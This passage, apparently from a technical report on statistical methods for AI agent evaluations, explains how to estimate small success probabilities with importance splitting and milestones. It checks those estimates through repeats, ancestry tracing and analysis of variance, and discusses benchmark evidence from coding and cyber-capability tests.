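Bréhier and colleagues show the same effect in a simulation that they could repeat millions of times. A particle moves at random in a landscape with two deep valleys, linked by an upper and a lower channel. A run starts at the edge of the first valley and succeeds if it reaches the second before falling back. Each experiment used adaptive splitting with 100 runs. The importance function was the particle's distance from the first valley, its closeness to the second, or its horizontal position.

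At the highest temperature tested, γ is about 2 × 10⁻⁹. With horizontal position as the importance function, all the successful runs used the lower channel in 98% of the experiments that had any successes, and the estimates from those experiments averaged 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. In 0.08% of experiments, all the successful runs used the upper channel, and the estimates averaged 2.3 × 10⁻⁶, about 4,000 times as high. These few experiments accounted for about three-quarters of the overall average. In a set of six million experiments, the 100 highest estimates accounted for about 60% of the average.

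By contrast, with distance from the first valley as the importance function, about half of the experiments used each channel, and the average estimates for the two were similar, at 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ and 2.3 × 10⁻⁹.

A second landscape shows that rarity alone doesn't cause the problem. With a single route to success, four importance functions gave similar errors, even for a probability too small to check by plain repetition. When Bréhier and colleagues changed the landscape to have two routes, horizontal position gave much larger errors than the other three functions, though γ was about the same.

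They infer that a good importance function should keep each route's share roughly constant as the score rises. An evaluator can check this by reading a sample of agent transcripts at each level. In the programming task, careful runs make up 1% of the entrances and about 90% of the successes, so Σ π\*²/π is about 81, where π is a route's share of entrances and π\* is its share of successes. The evaluator can also use these shares to see which kind of state should score higher.

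A milder apparent bias remains even if the importance function is q itself. Bréhier and colleagues note that if n grows and γ shrinks so that |ln γ| stays proportional to n, the ratio of the estimate to γ approaches a log-normal distribution, whose median lies below its mean. For adaptive splitting that discards one run at a time, the median estimate is about γ × e^(−|ln γ|/(2n)). With γ = 1/10,000, that is 0.63γ for ten runs and 0.95γ for 100 runs, so this effect matters only in very small experiments.

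### Repeating the whole experiment

The simplest check is to repeat the experiment from the beginning and compare the estimates. Suppose six repeats of the programming experiment give 0.8, 1.2, 19, 1.0, 0.6 and 19 in 100,000. Their mean is 6.9 in 100,000. The standard deviation is 9.3, so the standard error of the mean is 9.3/√6 = 3.8. This error bar is much more realistic than one from any single experiment, and the gap between 1 and 19 is a reason to look for a difference between the saved states.

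The repeats can also give similar estimates that are all wrong. Three repeats would all miss the careful runs 22% of the time, and six would 5% of the time. The estimates would then cluster around 1 in 100,000 and seem to confirm one another.

Bréhier and colleagues point out that, when the variance is inversely proportional to the total number of runs, many small experiments are as accurate as a few large ones on the same budget, and easier to run in parallel. An evaluator should take the plain mean of all the estimates, including zeros, because the median, or a mean without the outliers, would discard the experiments that correct the underestimate.

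Bréhier and colleagues also recommend using several importance functions. The estimator is unbiased for each, so the results should agree, and they advise adding repeats until the confidence intervals overlap. In the two-channel landscape at a much lower temperature, even six million repeats were not enough to make the intervals overlap. If intervals don't overlap, at least one is too narrow. Overlapping intervals are weaker evidence, because two functions can neglect the same route. It therefore helps to choose functions that favour different kinds of runs, such as one that counts passing tests and one that scores how much of the specification the agent has dealt with.

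An evaluator who uses adaptive splitting that discards one run at a time can also check the number of replacements. With an ideal importance function, this number has a Poisson distribution, so its variance across repeats should equal its mean. In the earlier example, which averaged 921 replacements, the standard deviation should then be about 30. Rolland and Simonnet found strong departures from the Poisson distribution when they used poor importance functions. Counts that differed by several hundred between repeats would give the evaluator reason to distrust the function.

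Low estimates can also come from a programming error, which repeating the experiment will not average out. Bréhier and colleagues tested a version of adaptive splitting that mishandles ties by replacing only one run at each step, even when several share the lowest score. Its average estimate was 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ for a probability of 3.6 × 10⁻⁴, and it was too low by a factor of almost 100 for a probability of 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰. These averages came from six million experiments, so they show a real bias. An evaluator can check for such errors by running the same code on an easier task, where ordinary repetition gives a reliable answer to compare against.

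### Tracing successes back to their ancestors

An evaluator can also find evidence of an estimate's reliability within a single experiment, by recording which saved state each run started from and tracing every success back to a first-stage run. Successes that descend from many first-stage runs are reassuring, but if nearly all of them descend from one or two, the estimate depends on a few lucky events. In one of Bréhier and colleagues' experiments, all 20 final runs descended from two of the original ones.

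Lee and Whiteley (2015), in *Variance estimation in the particle filter*, turn this family tree into an estimate of the variance. Particle filters are a family of simulation methods that select and copy samples much as splitting does. Each sample carries the number of its earliest ancestor, which they call its Eve index. For splitting with n runs in each of m stages and randomly drawn starting states, let Sᵢ be the number of successes that descend from first-stage run i, and S the total number of successes. Their formula becomes

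estimated relative variance = 1 − (n/(n − 1))^m × (1 − Σ(Sᵢ/S)²) ≈ Σ(Sᵢ/S)² − m/n

The main term is the sum of the squares of each family's share of the successes. If 50 families have equal shares, it is 1/50, which means a relative error of about 14%. If one family has all the successes, it is 1, which means a relative error of 100%.

Multiplying the exact expression by the square of the estimate of γ gives an unbiased estimate of the variance. Lee and Whiteley prove this for selection weights that are always positive, but in splitting, a run that misses a level has weight zero. A direct calculation shows that the result still holds for two stages. Let R be the number of saved states, and let qᵢ and qⱼ be the success probabilities from two of them. The expected value of SᵢSⱼ is n(n − 1)qᵢqⱼ/R². The estimate of γ is RS/n², so its square times 1 − Σ(Sᵢ/S)² is R²/n⁴ times the sum of SᵢSⱼ over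 pairs of different families. This product has expected value γ²((n − 1)/n)², which the factor (n/(n − 1))² in the formula corrects to γ². Subtracting this unbiased estimate of γ² from the square of the estimate of γ gives an unbiased estimate of the variance.

For adaptive methods, Du and Guyader prove in *Variance Estimation in Adaptive Sequential Monte Carlo* (2019) that the same formula converges to the right value as n grows, if the selection rule changes smoothly with the quantities the simulation estimates along the way. Adaptive multilevel splitting doesn't meet this condition, because a run either exceeds a level or doesn't. They expect the formula to work there too, but haven't proved it.

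The table compares two typical results of the programming experiment, each with 50 saved states and 100 copies of each state. The true relative error is 128% and the true CV² is 80. The last row uses the analysis of variance described below.

| | No careful run reaches the milestone | One careful run reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of experiments | 61% | 30% |
| Successes | 5, from 5 families | 95, of which 90 from one family |
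| Estimate of γ | 1 in 100,000 | 19 in 100,000 |
| Relative error if stages are independent | 47% | 17% |
| Relative error from the family tree | 45% | 95% |
| CV² from analysis of variance | 0 | 45 |

In the second column, the family tree shows the problem immediately. The usual calculation gives an error of only 17% because it treats the 95 successes as independent. But in the first column, every check looks normal. Like the estimate of γ, the variance estimate is unbiased, but this doesn't help in a single experiment. It is about 800 times too small in 61% of experiments, and the rest bring the average up to the true value.

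This makes it risky to use the estimated error to decide when to stop. Lee and Whiteley suggest doubling the number of runs until the estimated variance falls below a chosen limit, then doing one final experiment of that size. The method worked in their examples, but in the programming task it would often stop at once because no careful run had appeared. Setting a minimum number of first-stage runs in advance reduces this risk.

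After many stages, all the successes may descend from one first-stage run even if the importance function is good, and the estimated relative variance is then 1 whatever its true value. Olsson and Douc (2017), in *Numerically stable online estimation of variance in particle filters*, deal with this by tracing each run's ancestry through only the most recent steps. This introduces a bias that, under assumptions about the model, disappears quickly as they trace further back. For an agent it may not disappear quickly, because a shortcut taken early can decide the outcome many stages later.

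### Restarting each saved state several times

The family tree shows that a few saved states produced most of the successes, but not whether those states were better or just luckier. To find out, the evaluator can restart every saved state several times and apply a one-way analysis of variance, a standard method for separating real differences between groups from chance variation within them. This requires no extra runs if the next stage already restarts every saved state the same number of times.

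Let R be the number of saved states, c the number of restarts from each, p̂ᵢ the success rate from state i and p̄ the mean of these rates. The method calculates

between = c × Σ(p̂ᵢ − p̄)²/(R − 1)

within = c × Σ p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ)/(R(c − 1))

If all the states have the same true success rate, the between-state and within-state quantities have the same expected value. Otherwise, the between-state quantity is larger on average by cV, where V is the variance of the true success rates. So (between − within)/c estimates V, and dividing that estimate by p̄² gives an estimate of the squared coefficient of variation, CV².

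Take the login stage of the server task from the earlier sections, with 1,000 first-stage runs, 50 saved logins and 20 restarts from each. For the moment, count gaining administrator rights as success. Suppose that 37 of the logins never lead to administrator rights, seven do so once, one does so twice, and the other five do so 6, 7, 8, 9 and 11 times. That makes 50 successes in 1,000 runs, so p̄ is 0.05. The calculation gives

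between = 0.318, within = 0.034

V ≈ (0.318 − 0.034)/20 = 0.0142

CV² ≈ 0.0142/0.05² = 5.7

"Between" is more than nine times "within", and with 50 groups, chance alone would almost never produce a ratio that large. The evaluator can conclude that the logins really differ and look at the best five to see what they have in common.

These numbers also give the relative error. The squared shares of the families add up to 362/50² = 0.145, and subtracting 2/1,000 leaves 0.143. The square root of that is a relative error of 38%. The formula with CV² = 5.7 gives 39%. Treating the stages as independent gives 19%, so an evaluator who ignored the differences between logins would report half the true error.

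The estimate of CV² cannot exceed about R, the number of saved states, however large the true value is. It reaches that limit when one saved state accounts for all the successes. With 50 saved states, an estimate of 45 therefore means that CV² is large, but not that it is close to 45.

In a task with more stages, restarts that stop at the next level only measure differences in the chance of reaching it. Two logins may be equally likely to lead to administrator rights, but the sessions that follow may differ greatly in quality. To estimate the CV² of q, the restarts have to continue to final success. This is hardly possible from an early level, because almost all of them fail. An evaluator therefore needs both the restarts and the family tree, which covers the whole task.

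### Routes that never appear

These checks compare only runs that the simulation produced, so they cannot reveal a route that no run has taken. If none of n first-stage runs takes some route, the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence only that the route's probability is below about 3/n. With 5,000 runs, that bound is 6 in 10,000. If runs on the missing route always succeeded, γ could be about 60 times the reported 1 in 100,000.

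To rule out a missing contribution of 1 in 100,000, the evaluator would need about 300,000 first-stage runs. Plain repetition needs the same number of complete runs, all of them failures, to show that γ itself is below 1 in 100,000. So when a route must begin in the first stage and nothing is known about the chance of success along it, splitting can't give a tighter guarantee than plain repetition with as many complete runs as splitting has first-stage runs.

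An evaluator can also look for such routes by instructing the agent to work carefully or by having a person prepare a careful solution up to the milestone. If 18 of 20 restarts from that solution succeed, the importance function is giving the same score to very different states at the milestone. Runs from a prepared state can't be included in the estimate of γ, but they show which early signs of careful work a better importance function should reward.

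## Hand-written milestones as an importance function for agent tasks

A list of milestones is an importance function with only a few values. It rises by one when the agent reaches a milestone and stays constant in between. Multiplying the success rates between milestones gives the success probability only if the agent has to pass them all in the listed order. The usual error bar is right only if the states in which agents pass a milestone are about equally likely to lead to success.

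### An early test on ten tasks

Højmark and colleagues tested the milestone method in 2024 with GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which far more capable models have since replaced. They began with a simulated two-step task in which each step had a success rate of 1/20. Estimating the overall success rate from 100 runs per step gave a variance 9.5 times lower than estimating it from 100 complete runs, close to the 9.6 given by the exact formula for independent steps. The two approaches take about the same compute if each step is half of a run.

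Adding milestones had diminishing returns, and eight did nearly as well as sixteen. The formula explains this, because for γ = 1/400 the sum of the odds against passing each stage falls from 38 with two equal stages to 8.9 with eight, but only to 7.3 with sixteen.

They also prove that milestones can't increase the variance, because the odds against passing the separate stages never add up to more than the odds against the whole task. But they assume the stages are independent. When an early decision determines the outcome and the milestones don't reflect it, splitting can do worse than complete runs, as in the earlier example.

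The ten real tasks came mainly from GAIA, a set of test questions for general-purpose assistants, and had two to eight milestones each. The agents used a terminal, ran Python code and solved logic and maths problems. The prompt included instructions to submit an answer at each milestone. Højmark and colleagues chose tasks in which each step depends on the result of the one before, which should favour the method.

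They did 100 complete runs of each task and 100 runs for each milestone. A run for a later milestone continued from a randomly chosen run that had passed the previous milestone, with the same text and the same number of messages left. They graded the complete runs under two rules. The strict rule required a run to submit every milestone answer correctly and in order, while the other counted only the final answer.

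The table gives the results for seven of the tasks. The upper limit is the 97.5% limit of the milestone estimate.

| Task | Milestone estimate | Upper limit | Success in order | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modify a script twice | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |
| Fibonacci calculation | 24.8% | 32.8% | 27% | 29% |
| Scavenger hunt through folders | 39.2% | 47.7% | 46% | 79% |
| Freon volume | 55.6% | 64.9% | 58% | 91% |
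| Collatz sequence | 66.6% | 75.3% | 72% | 76% |
| Food sales | 76.9% | 84.4% | 73% | 95% |
| Repeated doubling | 95.2% | 96.6% | 96% | 96% |

The estimates fitted well when order counted, and only the script task fell outside its interval. But the observed rate was above the upper limit in seven of the ten tasks when only the final answer counted.

Two of those seven misses are weak evidence because they are smaller than the standard error, which is about 4 percentage points for a rate measured in 100 runs. The Collatz task missed by 0.7 points and another task by 1.8. The misses on the scavenger hunt, the Freon task and the food sales task are much too large to be due to chance. In the scavenger hunt, 33 of the 79 runs with the right final answer had not passed every milestone in order.

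Except on the script task, the estimates were too low by at most a factor of two. But the agents often completed most of these tasks, and an estimate of 50% can't be too low by more than a factor of two. The error can be much larger when success is rare. If 1 run in 10,000 succeeds by the planned route and 1 in 100 succeeds by another, the milestone estimate is about 100 times too low.

### Seven poor starting states

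The script task shows two other problems. Only seven of the 100 first-stage runs passed the first milestone, and the work in those runs was poor. The second stage started from those seven states, and the overall estimate was 0.1%, although 1 of the 100 complete runs had passed both milestones. With the uniform prior that Højmark and colleagues used, 100 failures in the second stage would give about the same estimate of 0.1%.

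The interval around the 0.1% is too narrow because it treats the 100 second-stage runs as independent, even though they start from only seven saved states. If the true success probability is 1%, about one in seven of the runs that pass the first milestone should succeed. If every saved state had that chance of success, 100 failures in a row would be practically impossible. But if one state in seven always led to success and the others always led to failure, there would be a 34% chance that all seven saved states led to failure, and every second-stage run would then fail. Repeating the whole experiment would average out this entrance-state variation.

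The disagreement could also be luck in the complete runs. If the true rate is 0.1%, 100 complete runs still have a 10% chance of at least one success.

When the researchers restarted the second stage from a human-written solution to the first, the estimate rose to 4.3%. More than half of the second-stage runs must have succeeded, compared with almost none from the agent's own states. More runs from the human-written state would not correct this error, because they would still measure the success rate from that state rather than from the states the agent reaches itself.

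The milestone method can go wrong in three ways. Differences among entrance states add variance. Prepared starting states add a bias, which can be upward or downward. Requiring milestones in an order the task doesn't need makes the estimate too low, but the evaluator can avoid that by defining the levels differently.

### Counting runs that skip a milestone

Agents got the right final answer without passing every milestone for several reasons. One milestone question had only twelve possible answers, so an agent that had failed the earlier steps could still guess correctly one time in twelve. In a problem about a runner's speed, the milestone was in kilometres per hour, but the agent worked in marathons per hour. Agents also forgot to submit an intermediate answer or used the wrong syntax.

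Every successful run counts if level k means that the agent has passed milestone k or a later one, or has finished the task. The importance function is then the number of the highest-numbered milestone the agent has passed, and it takes its highest value exactly when the task is finished. A run that never passes milestone 2 still reaches level 2 by the time it finishes, so the levels are nested and the splitting estimate is unbiased.

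The evaluator also has to stop treating a missed milestone as the end of a run. Højmark and colleagues ended each stage at the agent's next milestone submission, so an agent that submitted a wrong intermediate answer could not go on to finish the task. Under the new definition, the run continues until it reaches the level or runs out of time, messages or tokens. If a run finishes the task early, the evaluator keeps its final state with the other saved states, and every copy of it counts as an immediate success in later stages.

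In the server task, suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the logged-in runs finds the readable backup copy and finishes without administrator rights. This raises the success probability from 1 to 1.5 in 10,000, but multiplying the ordinary milestone rates still gives 1 in 10,000, which is a third too low. If level 2 is instead defined as "has administrator rights or has finished", the stage success rates change from 0.05, 0.05 and 0.04 to 0.05, 0.051 and 0.0588, and their product is 1.5 in 10,000.

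This removes the bias but adds variance. With 1,000 runs per stage, only one second-stage run on average finds the backup copy. In 37% of experiments no run finds it, and the estimate is still about 1 in 10,000. At level 2, 2% of the entrance states are finished runs with q = 1, and the rest have q = 0.04. If the logins are all equally good, the relative error is 39%, compared with 149% for 3,000 complete runs. If the other route skips every milestone and its own early steps don't raise the score, splitting estimates that route's share no better than complete runs would.

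Letting runs continue after a missed milestone also takes more compute. For four equal stages and γ = 1/10,000, the earlier table implies about 2.4 times as much for the same accuracy. This increase is small compared with the compute that splitting saves. An evaluator who doesn't have enough compute for this can continue a random tenth of the runs that miss a milestone and give them ten times the weight, which keeps the estimate unbiased but increases its variance.

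### Tasks with and without a fixed order

Some tasks leave little choice of route. In one of Phuong and colleagues' tasks, the agent has to set up a Bitcoin wallet, and the milestones are downloading the software, creating the wallet and generating an address. An address normally comes from a wallet, but a short program can compute a valid one from a random number without any wallet software. The words "or has finished" are therefore worth including even when the order seems forced.

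Other milestone lists impose an order that the task doesn't require. In Phuong and colleagues' "Build product" task, the list puts signing up for a food-data service before installing Flask, a Python package for web applications, but the agent could just as well install Flask first.

Tasks that consist of fixing several bugs have no natural order at all. Suppose that a program has three bugs and the agent chooses at random which one to work on next. It fixes that bug one time in ten and gives up after a failure. It fixes all three with probability 1/1,000. A milestone list that requires bug A, then B, then C counts only one of the six possible orders and gives

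1/30 × 1/20 × 1/10 = 1/6,000

With five bugs, the result would be 120 times too low. If the levels are one, two and three bugs fixed, regardless of which bugs are fixed first, each stage has a success rate of 1/10 and multiplying these rates gives the correct probability.

Even if bug A counts whenever the agent fixes it, the estimate is too low when the next stage starts from a prepared program in which only A is fixed. An agent that had already fixed C loses that work. In the example, the three rates become 0.037, 0.055 and 0.1, and their product is about a fifth of the true probability.

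Counting bugs works less well when they differ in difficulty. Suppose there are two bugs, and the agent fixes one 50% of the time and the other 2% of the time. Of the runs that have fixed one bug, only 4% have fixed the hard one, but those runs produce half of the successes. CV² at this level is 5.8. The relative variance is 50/n, compared with 28/n if all the entrance states were alike and 99/n for n complete runs. The evaluator would do better to give more credit for the hard bug.

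Some tasks fall between these extremes because their order is only partly fixed. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents the development of seven open-source programs as graphs of 98 milestones with 109 dependencies. A milestone becomes available when the agent has submitted all its prerequisites, and unrelated milestones can come in either order. *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (2025) lists eleven milestones for an attack on a test system. Nine usually occur in sequence, but the attacker can look for higher privileges while spreading to other machines, and can find passwords at any stage. For such tasks, the number of milestones passed is a safer score than the position of the last one, since an agent can find a password early without having done the steps listed before it.

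### How far prepared states mislead

Two benchmarks for coding agents compare performance from prepared states with performance from states the agents produced themselves, and both report a large gap. In *SWE-Milestone*, agents scored over 80% when each milestone started from the project's real code, but at most 38% when they built on their own earlier work. These scores combine new features that work with old features that still work, so they aren't success probabilities.

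In *ChainSWE*, Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026) collected 100 chains of related bugs from Python projects, nearly all of them three bugs long, and tested seven models on them with three ways of managing the agent's context. In one mode, the agent started each bug from code that already contained the developers' fixes for all the earlier ones. In another, it worked through the chain and kept its own changes. On average, agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when starting from the developers' fixes and 36.5% when starting from their own changes. GPT-5.5 fixed 61%, 70% and 76% of the first, second and third bugs when building on the developers' fixes, and 63%, 41% and 28% when building on its own changes.

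These differences overstate the effect on a milestone estimate, because agents that failed to fix a bug still went on to the next one. Many of the later attempts therefore started from code that still contained an earlier bug, whereas a milestone product uses only runs that have passed every earlier milestone.

The share of chains in which the agent fixed every bug allows a fairer comparison. It averages 20.0% when each run starts from prepared code and 17.0% when the agent continues from its own code. Runs in the prepared mode are separate and start from prescribed states, so 20.0% is what multiplying the milestone success probabilities would predict, averaged over the chains. Prepared states therefore overstate success by a factor of only 1.18. An agent in a three-bug chain inherits its own code twice. If each further inheritance had the same effect, the overestimate would reach a factor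 of about two over ten milestones.

ChainSWE may understate the problem for harder tasks. An agent passes a ChainSWE milestone only if its code passes all the tests for that bug, which excludes many poor entrance states. In the script task that Højmark and colleagues used, an agent needed only a correct submission to pass a milestone.

Prepared states can also make an agent look worse. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a survey of AI agents for security testing, describes a benchmark that gives the agent an ordinary user account and tests whether it can gain administrator rights. The survey points out that preset states are idealised and that isolating the stages cuts off information from earlier ones. An agent that had broken in by itself might have seen passwords or configuration files that helped it later. Clean-sheet certificates would fail here, because they rely on success rates from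 prepared states being upper bounds.

Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, propose measuring the gap directly. An evaluator multiplies the success rates from the checkpoints and compares the product with the success rate of complete runs:

residual = ln(predicted success rate/observed success rate)

If an agent repairs each of four faults 80% of the time from checkpoints, its predicted success rate on full runs is 0.8⁴, or 41%. If it completes 10% of full runs, the residual is ln(0.41/0.10) = 1.41. For ChainSWE, the averages above give a residual of ln(20.0/17.0) = 0.16. For the scavenger hunt, where many agents skipped milestones, the residual is ln(0.392/0.79) = −0.70.

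A residual close to zero doesn't prove that the milestones are sound. It is pushed up by prepared states that are more favourable than those the agent reaches itself, and down by routes to success that the milestones don't recognise, so the two errors can cancel. The calculation also needs observed successes, which are missing when γ is tiny. An evaluator could calculate the residual on an easier version of the task or with a more capable agent, but the agent may then make different mistakes or find different shortcuts.

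Peng and colleagues also warn that, with prepared states, a valid solution to one stage may not fit the next checkpoint. For example, an agent that stores its data in a different format has still passed the milestone "data stored", but the prepared code for the next stage is written for the original format. Restarting from the agent's own saved states avoids this problem, as long as the later milestone tests also accept the different format.

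### What current evaluations record

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, scores partial progress in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI describes its simulated networks as sequential attack chains, so the order of the steps is at least partly built in. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents learned only whether they had finished. Recording milestones without telling the agent leaves its behaviour unchanged, whereas asking for a submission at each milestone shows it how to divide up the task.

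In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and finished a second simulated network in 3 of 10.

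The average number of steps completed is a poor guide to the success probability γ. Opus 4.6 would average 16 steps if every run stopped halfway (γ = 0), or if half the runs finished and the other half completed no steps (γ = 1/2).

The average and the completion rate together give a rough check on whether the steps are equally hard. If all 32 steps were equally hard and a run ended at its first failure, 3 completions in 10 would mean a success rate of 96% per step and an average of 18 steps completed. Mythos Preview's average of 22 is higher because its seven unsuccessful attempts completed about 18 steps on average, compared with the 12 that equally hard steps would predict. The harder steps may therefore come late in the attack, but seven attempts are too few to be sure.

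Benchmarks also differ in how they treat skipped stages. *Reveree* (2026), which tests agents that work out how a compiled program functions, illustrates this with example runs through eight stages. One run reaches the first four stages and fails. Another reaches only the first two and the last two, but solves the problem. Both runs score 4 out of 8 if every stage reached counts, but if only the unbroken sequence from the start counts, the failed run scores 4 and the solved run scores 2.

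Neither score can serve as an importance function as it stands, because the solved run must have the highest value. *Reveree* reports the share of runs that reached each stage rather than a cumulative curve, which would hide the stages that the solved run skipped. This is sensible for diagnosing an agent, but splitting needs the cumulative curve, in which the solved run counts as having reached every level.

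Many benchmarks give partial credit for subtasks completed in any order. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) defines progress as the share of subgoals an agent has achieved. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) gives credit for subtasks of long terminal tasks, and its successor, *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), has 77 such tasks. In the original version, 17 models completed 6.4% of tasks on average, and many runs timed out after partial progress. Subtask credit would give splitting many more levels than a short milestone list. But runs with the same credit may have completed different subtasks, so their chances of finishing can differ widely.

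Some checks come too late to use as levels. *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026) records the first of nine requirements that a run fails, checked in a fixed order, though the agent may call its tools in any order that respects their dependencies. One requirement, that the agent has made no unrequested changes, can't be confirmed until the run ends, when there is no unfinished state left to copy. In the penetration-testing benchmark, people decide which milestones each run achieved by comparing it with a known solution. An evaluator could use such milestones as levels only if a program could detect them during the run.

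Stage-by-stage success rates are harder to find than totals. *FDE-Bench* (2026), in which agents set up software to run on a server cluster, sorts failed runs by the stage where they failed. The largest group, 110 of 313, built the software but never got it running stably. Even so, 88% of the runs that built the software passed this stage. Of the roughly 790 that passed, at least 74% went on to succeed, since the other stages combined account for only 203 failures. By the earlier rule, an evaluator should merge stages this easy, and with a success rate this high, splitting isn't needed.

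In ChainSWE, the stages seem to be about equally hard for runs that fixed the earlier bugs. GPT-5.5 fixed the first bug in 63% of sequential runs and the whole chain in about 23%, so about 36% of the runs that fixed the first bug also fixed the second and third. That is about 60% per bug if those two were equally hard. But ChainSWE kept only chains in which another model could fix more than half of the bugs from prepared code, which removed the kind of nearly impossible step that a dangerous task might contain.

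*I2O2I-Nav* (2026), a benchmark for agents that navigate from one building to another, divides the number of runs that complete each stage by the number that completed all earlier stages. This ratio is the observed value of pₖ, and it is undefined, not zero, if no run completed the earlier stages. *FeatureArc* (2026), which tests coding agents on a series of changes to the same program, also reports how often agents pass a stage after passing all earlier ones, but pools the later stages into one rate.

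Success rates pooled over several tasks can make equally difficult stages look unequal. If an agent passes each of three stages 90% of the time in one task and 10% of the time in another, the pooled rates are 50%, 82% and 89%, because most runs that get past the first stage come from the easy task. Someone who placed levels using those rates would divide the first stage and merge the last two, though the hard task needs all three stages and the easy one needs no splitting. The evaluator has to place levels using success rates from the task in question, and needs the number of runs that reached each stage to see which rates are based on only a few runs.

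## Building an importance function when the chance of success is unknown

A rough approximation to q(x), the probability of success from state x, is often a good enough importance function. Simulation researchers have several ways to build one, but most need a mathematical model of the system, which an agent evaluator doesn't have. Learned functions need only recorded runs and a way to compare states.

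### Starting from the goal

Garvels and colleagues start at the goal and simulate backwards in time. Their method applies to a process that moves at random between states and spends a fixed share of its time, π(x), in each state x in the long run. If the process steps from x to y with probability p(x, y), the reversed process steps from y to x with probability π(x)p(x, y)/π(y). Along a whole path from x to a goal state y, the intermediate values of π cancel, which leaves

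forward probability of the path = (π(y)/π(x)) × backward probability of the path

q(x) is the sum of the probabilities of all paths from x that reach the goal without failing first. Suppose the system spends a billionth of its time in y and a thousandth in x. If the reversed process follows a given path from y to x one time in ten, the forward process follows it from x to y one time in 10 million. A few dozen backward runs can therefore measure the probability of a path that forward runs would almost never take.

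Garvels and colleagues don't know which goal states successful runs arrive in, so they approximate this from the long-run shares. They warn that the resulting error makes backward simulation unsuitable for estimating γ, but it has little effect on a ranking of states. In their nine versions of the two-queue network, the natural importance function needed between 7 and about 1,150 times as much computing time as the estimated one, if their error estimates can be trusted. The estimated function typically needed about eight times as much as the exact q. With three queues, they could not compute the exact q, and noise in the estimates made the runs' scores jump erratically until they smoothed the function.

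L'Ecuyer and colleagues judge that the method has limited use for large and complicated models. It cannot be used for language-model agents, because nobody can run an agent backwards from a finished task.

### Functions from the most likely route

Large-deviations theory describes how rare events happen in systems with weak random noise. If ε is the strength of the noise, the probability of the event behaves like e^(−V/ε) as ε shrinks, where V is the smallest action of any path to the event. A path's action measures how unlikely the path is, so the path with the smallest action is the most likely one. *Computing non-equilibrium trajectories by a deep learning approach* (Simonnet, 2022) trains neural networks to find such paths by minimising the action, without simulating any rare events. If V(x) is the smallest action of any path from state x to the event, then ln q(x) is roughly −V(x)/ε,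 and −V(x) can serve as the importance function.

Usually only an approximation W(x) to this cost is available. In *Splitting for rare event simulation: A large deviation approach to design and analysis*, Dean and Dupuis (2009) worked out which approximations are safe with fixed splitting. W must not fall along any route by more than the cost of that route. They proved that otherwise the number of runs grows exponentially as the event becomes rarer.

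Take, for example, a queue in which arrivals are half as frequent as departures. Starting from x customers, the chance of reaching L before the queue empties is about 2^(x − L), so each additional customer raises the logarithm of that chance by ln 2. If the function W falls by ln 2 per customer, the simulation splits each run into two copies at each level, half of the copies reach the next level, and the number of runs stays steady. If W falls by ln 3 per customer, the simulation makes three copies, half still reach the next level, and the number of runs grows by 50% at every level.

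### Scores from a model or a specification

A computer can also derive the function from a formal model. Budde, D'Argenio and Hartmanns (2019), in *Automated compositional importance splitting*, search backwards from the goal through the possible transitions and score each state based on how many steps it is from the goal. The full set of states is usually too large for this, so they search each component separately and combine the scores. L'Ecuyer and colleagues' second function for the two queues was a step count of this kind, and it came close to the ideal. But a plain step count ignores probabilities, so it ranks a state one nearly impossible step from the goal above a state three easy steps away.

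In *Importance Splitting for Statistical Model Checking Rare Properties*, Jegourel, Legay and Sedwards (2013) derive the levels from a logical description of success. If success means "A and B and C", the levels can be "A", then "A and B", then all three. This gives the same kind of function as a list of milestones, and it has the same problem with runs that achieve B before A.

The score may also need to depend on time. Bréhier and Lelièvre (2018), in *On a New Class of Score Functions to Estimate Tail Probabilities*, study events that count only at a final moment, such as a quantity being above a threshold when the clock stops. If the score is just the current value of the quantity, every run may pass the threshold and then fall back before the end, making the estimate zero. They therefore let the score depend on time as well. The same problem arises when an agent's code passes the tests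 halfway through a run but fails them at the deadline. *Constructing efficient score functions for rare event simulation in high-dimensional ocean-climate models* uses a version of adaptive splitting in which every state at or after the time limit gets the lowest score.

### Learning from earlier runs

In 1984, Booth and Hendricks proposed learning the importance function from simulations of particles passing through a shield. As L'Ecuyer and colleagues describe it, they divide the states into regions and estimate the average q in each region as the fraction of the runs entering it that reach the goal. These fractions become the importance function for the next simulation, which produces better estimates, and the process repeats.

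Measuring q from runs requires no theory of the system, but some of the runs must succeed. If q is 1/1,000 in a region, measuring it to within 10% takes about 100,000 runs started there. Early regions are the hardest to measure because q is smallest there. All states in a region also get the same score, however much they differ. Later methods get more information from each run by combining pieces of different runs.

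### The analogue Markov chain

*Coupling rare event algorithms with data-based learned committor functions* (Lucente, Rolland and colleagues, 2021) builds on the old idea from weather forecasting that similar situations develop in similar ways. Its method has five steps.

1. Simulate the system for a long time and save its state at regular intervals.
2. For each saved state, find the 150 saved states closest to it, which they call its analogues.
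3. Assume that the system can move from that state to any of the 150 states that came directly after the analogues, each with probability 1/150.
4. Set q to 1 at the goal and 0 at failure. At every other saved state, q must equal its average over the 150 possible next states. Solve these linear equations.
5. For a new state, take a weighted average of q over the ten closest saved states, with more weight on closer ones.

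The assumed moves form a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one. The weights in the last step give neighbouring states different scores, because ties would force adaptive splitting to discard many runs at once.

The chain can combine parts of different runs into a route to success that no single run has completed. Suppose ten recorded runs passed through a state s and all of them failed. Labelling each state by the outcome of its own run would give s a value of 0. But suppose one in ten of the states that came after the analogues of s resembles another state, t, from which one in ten recorded runs succeeded. If none of the other next states lead to success, the chain gives s a value of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

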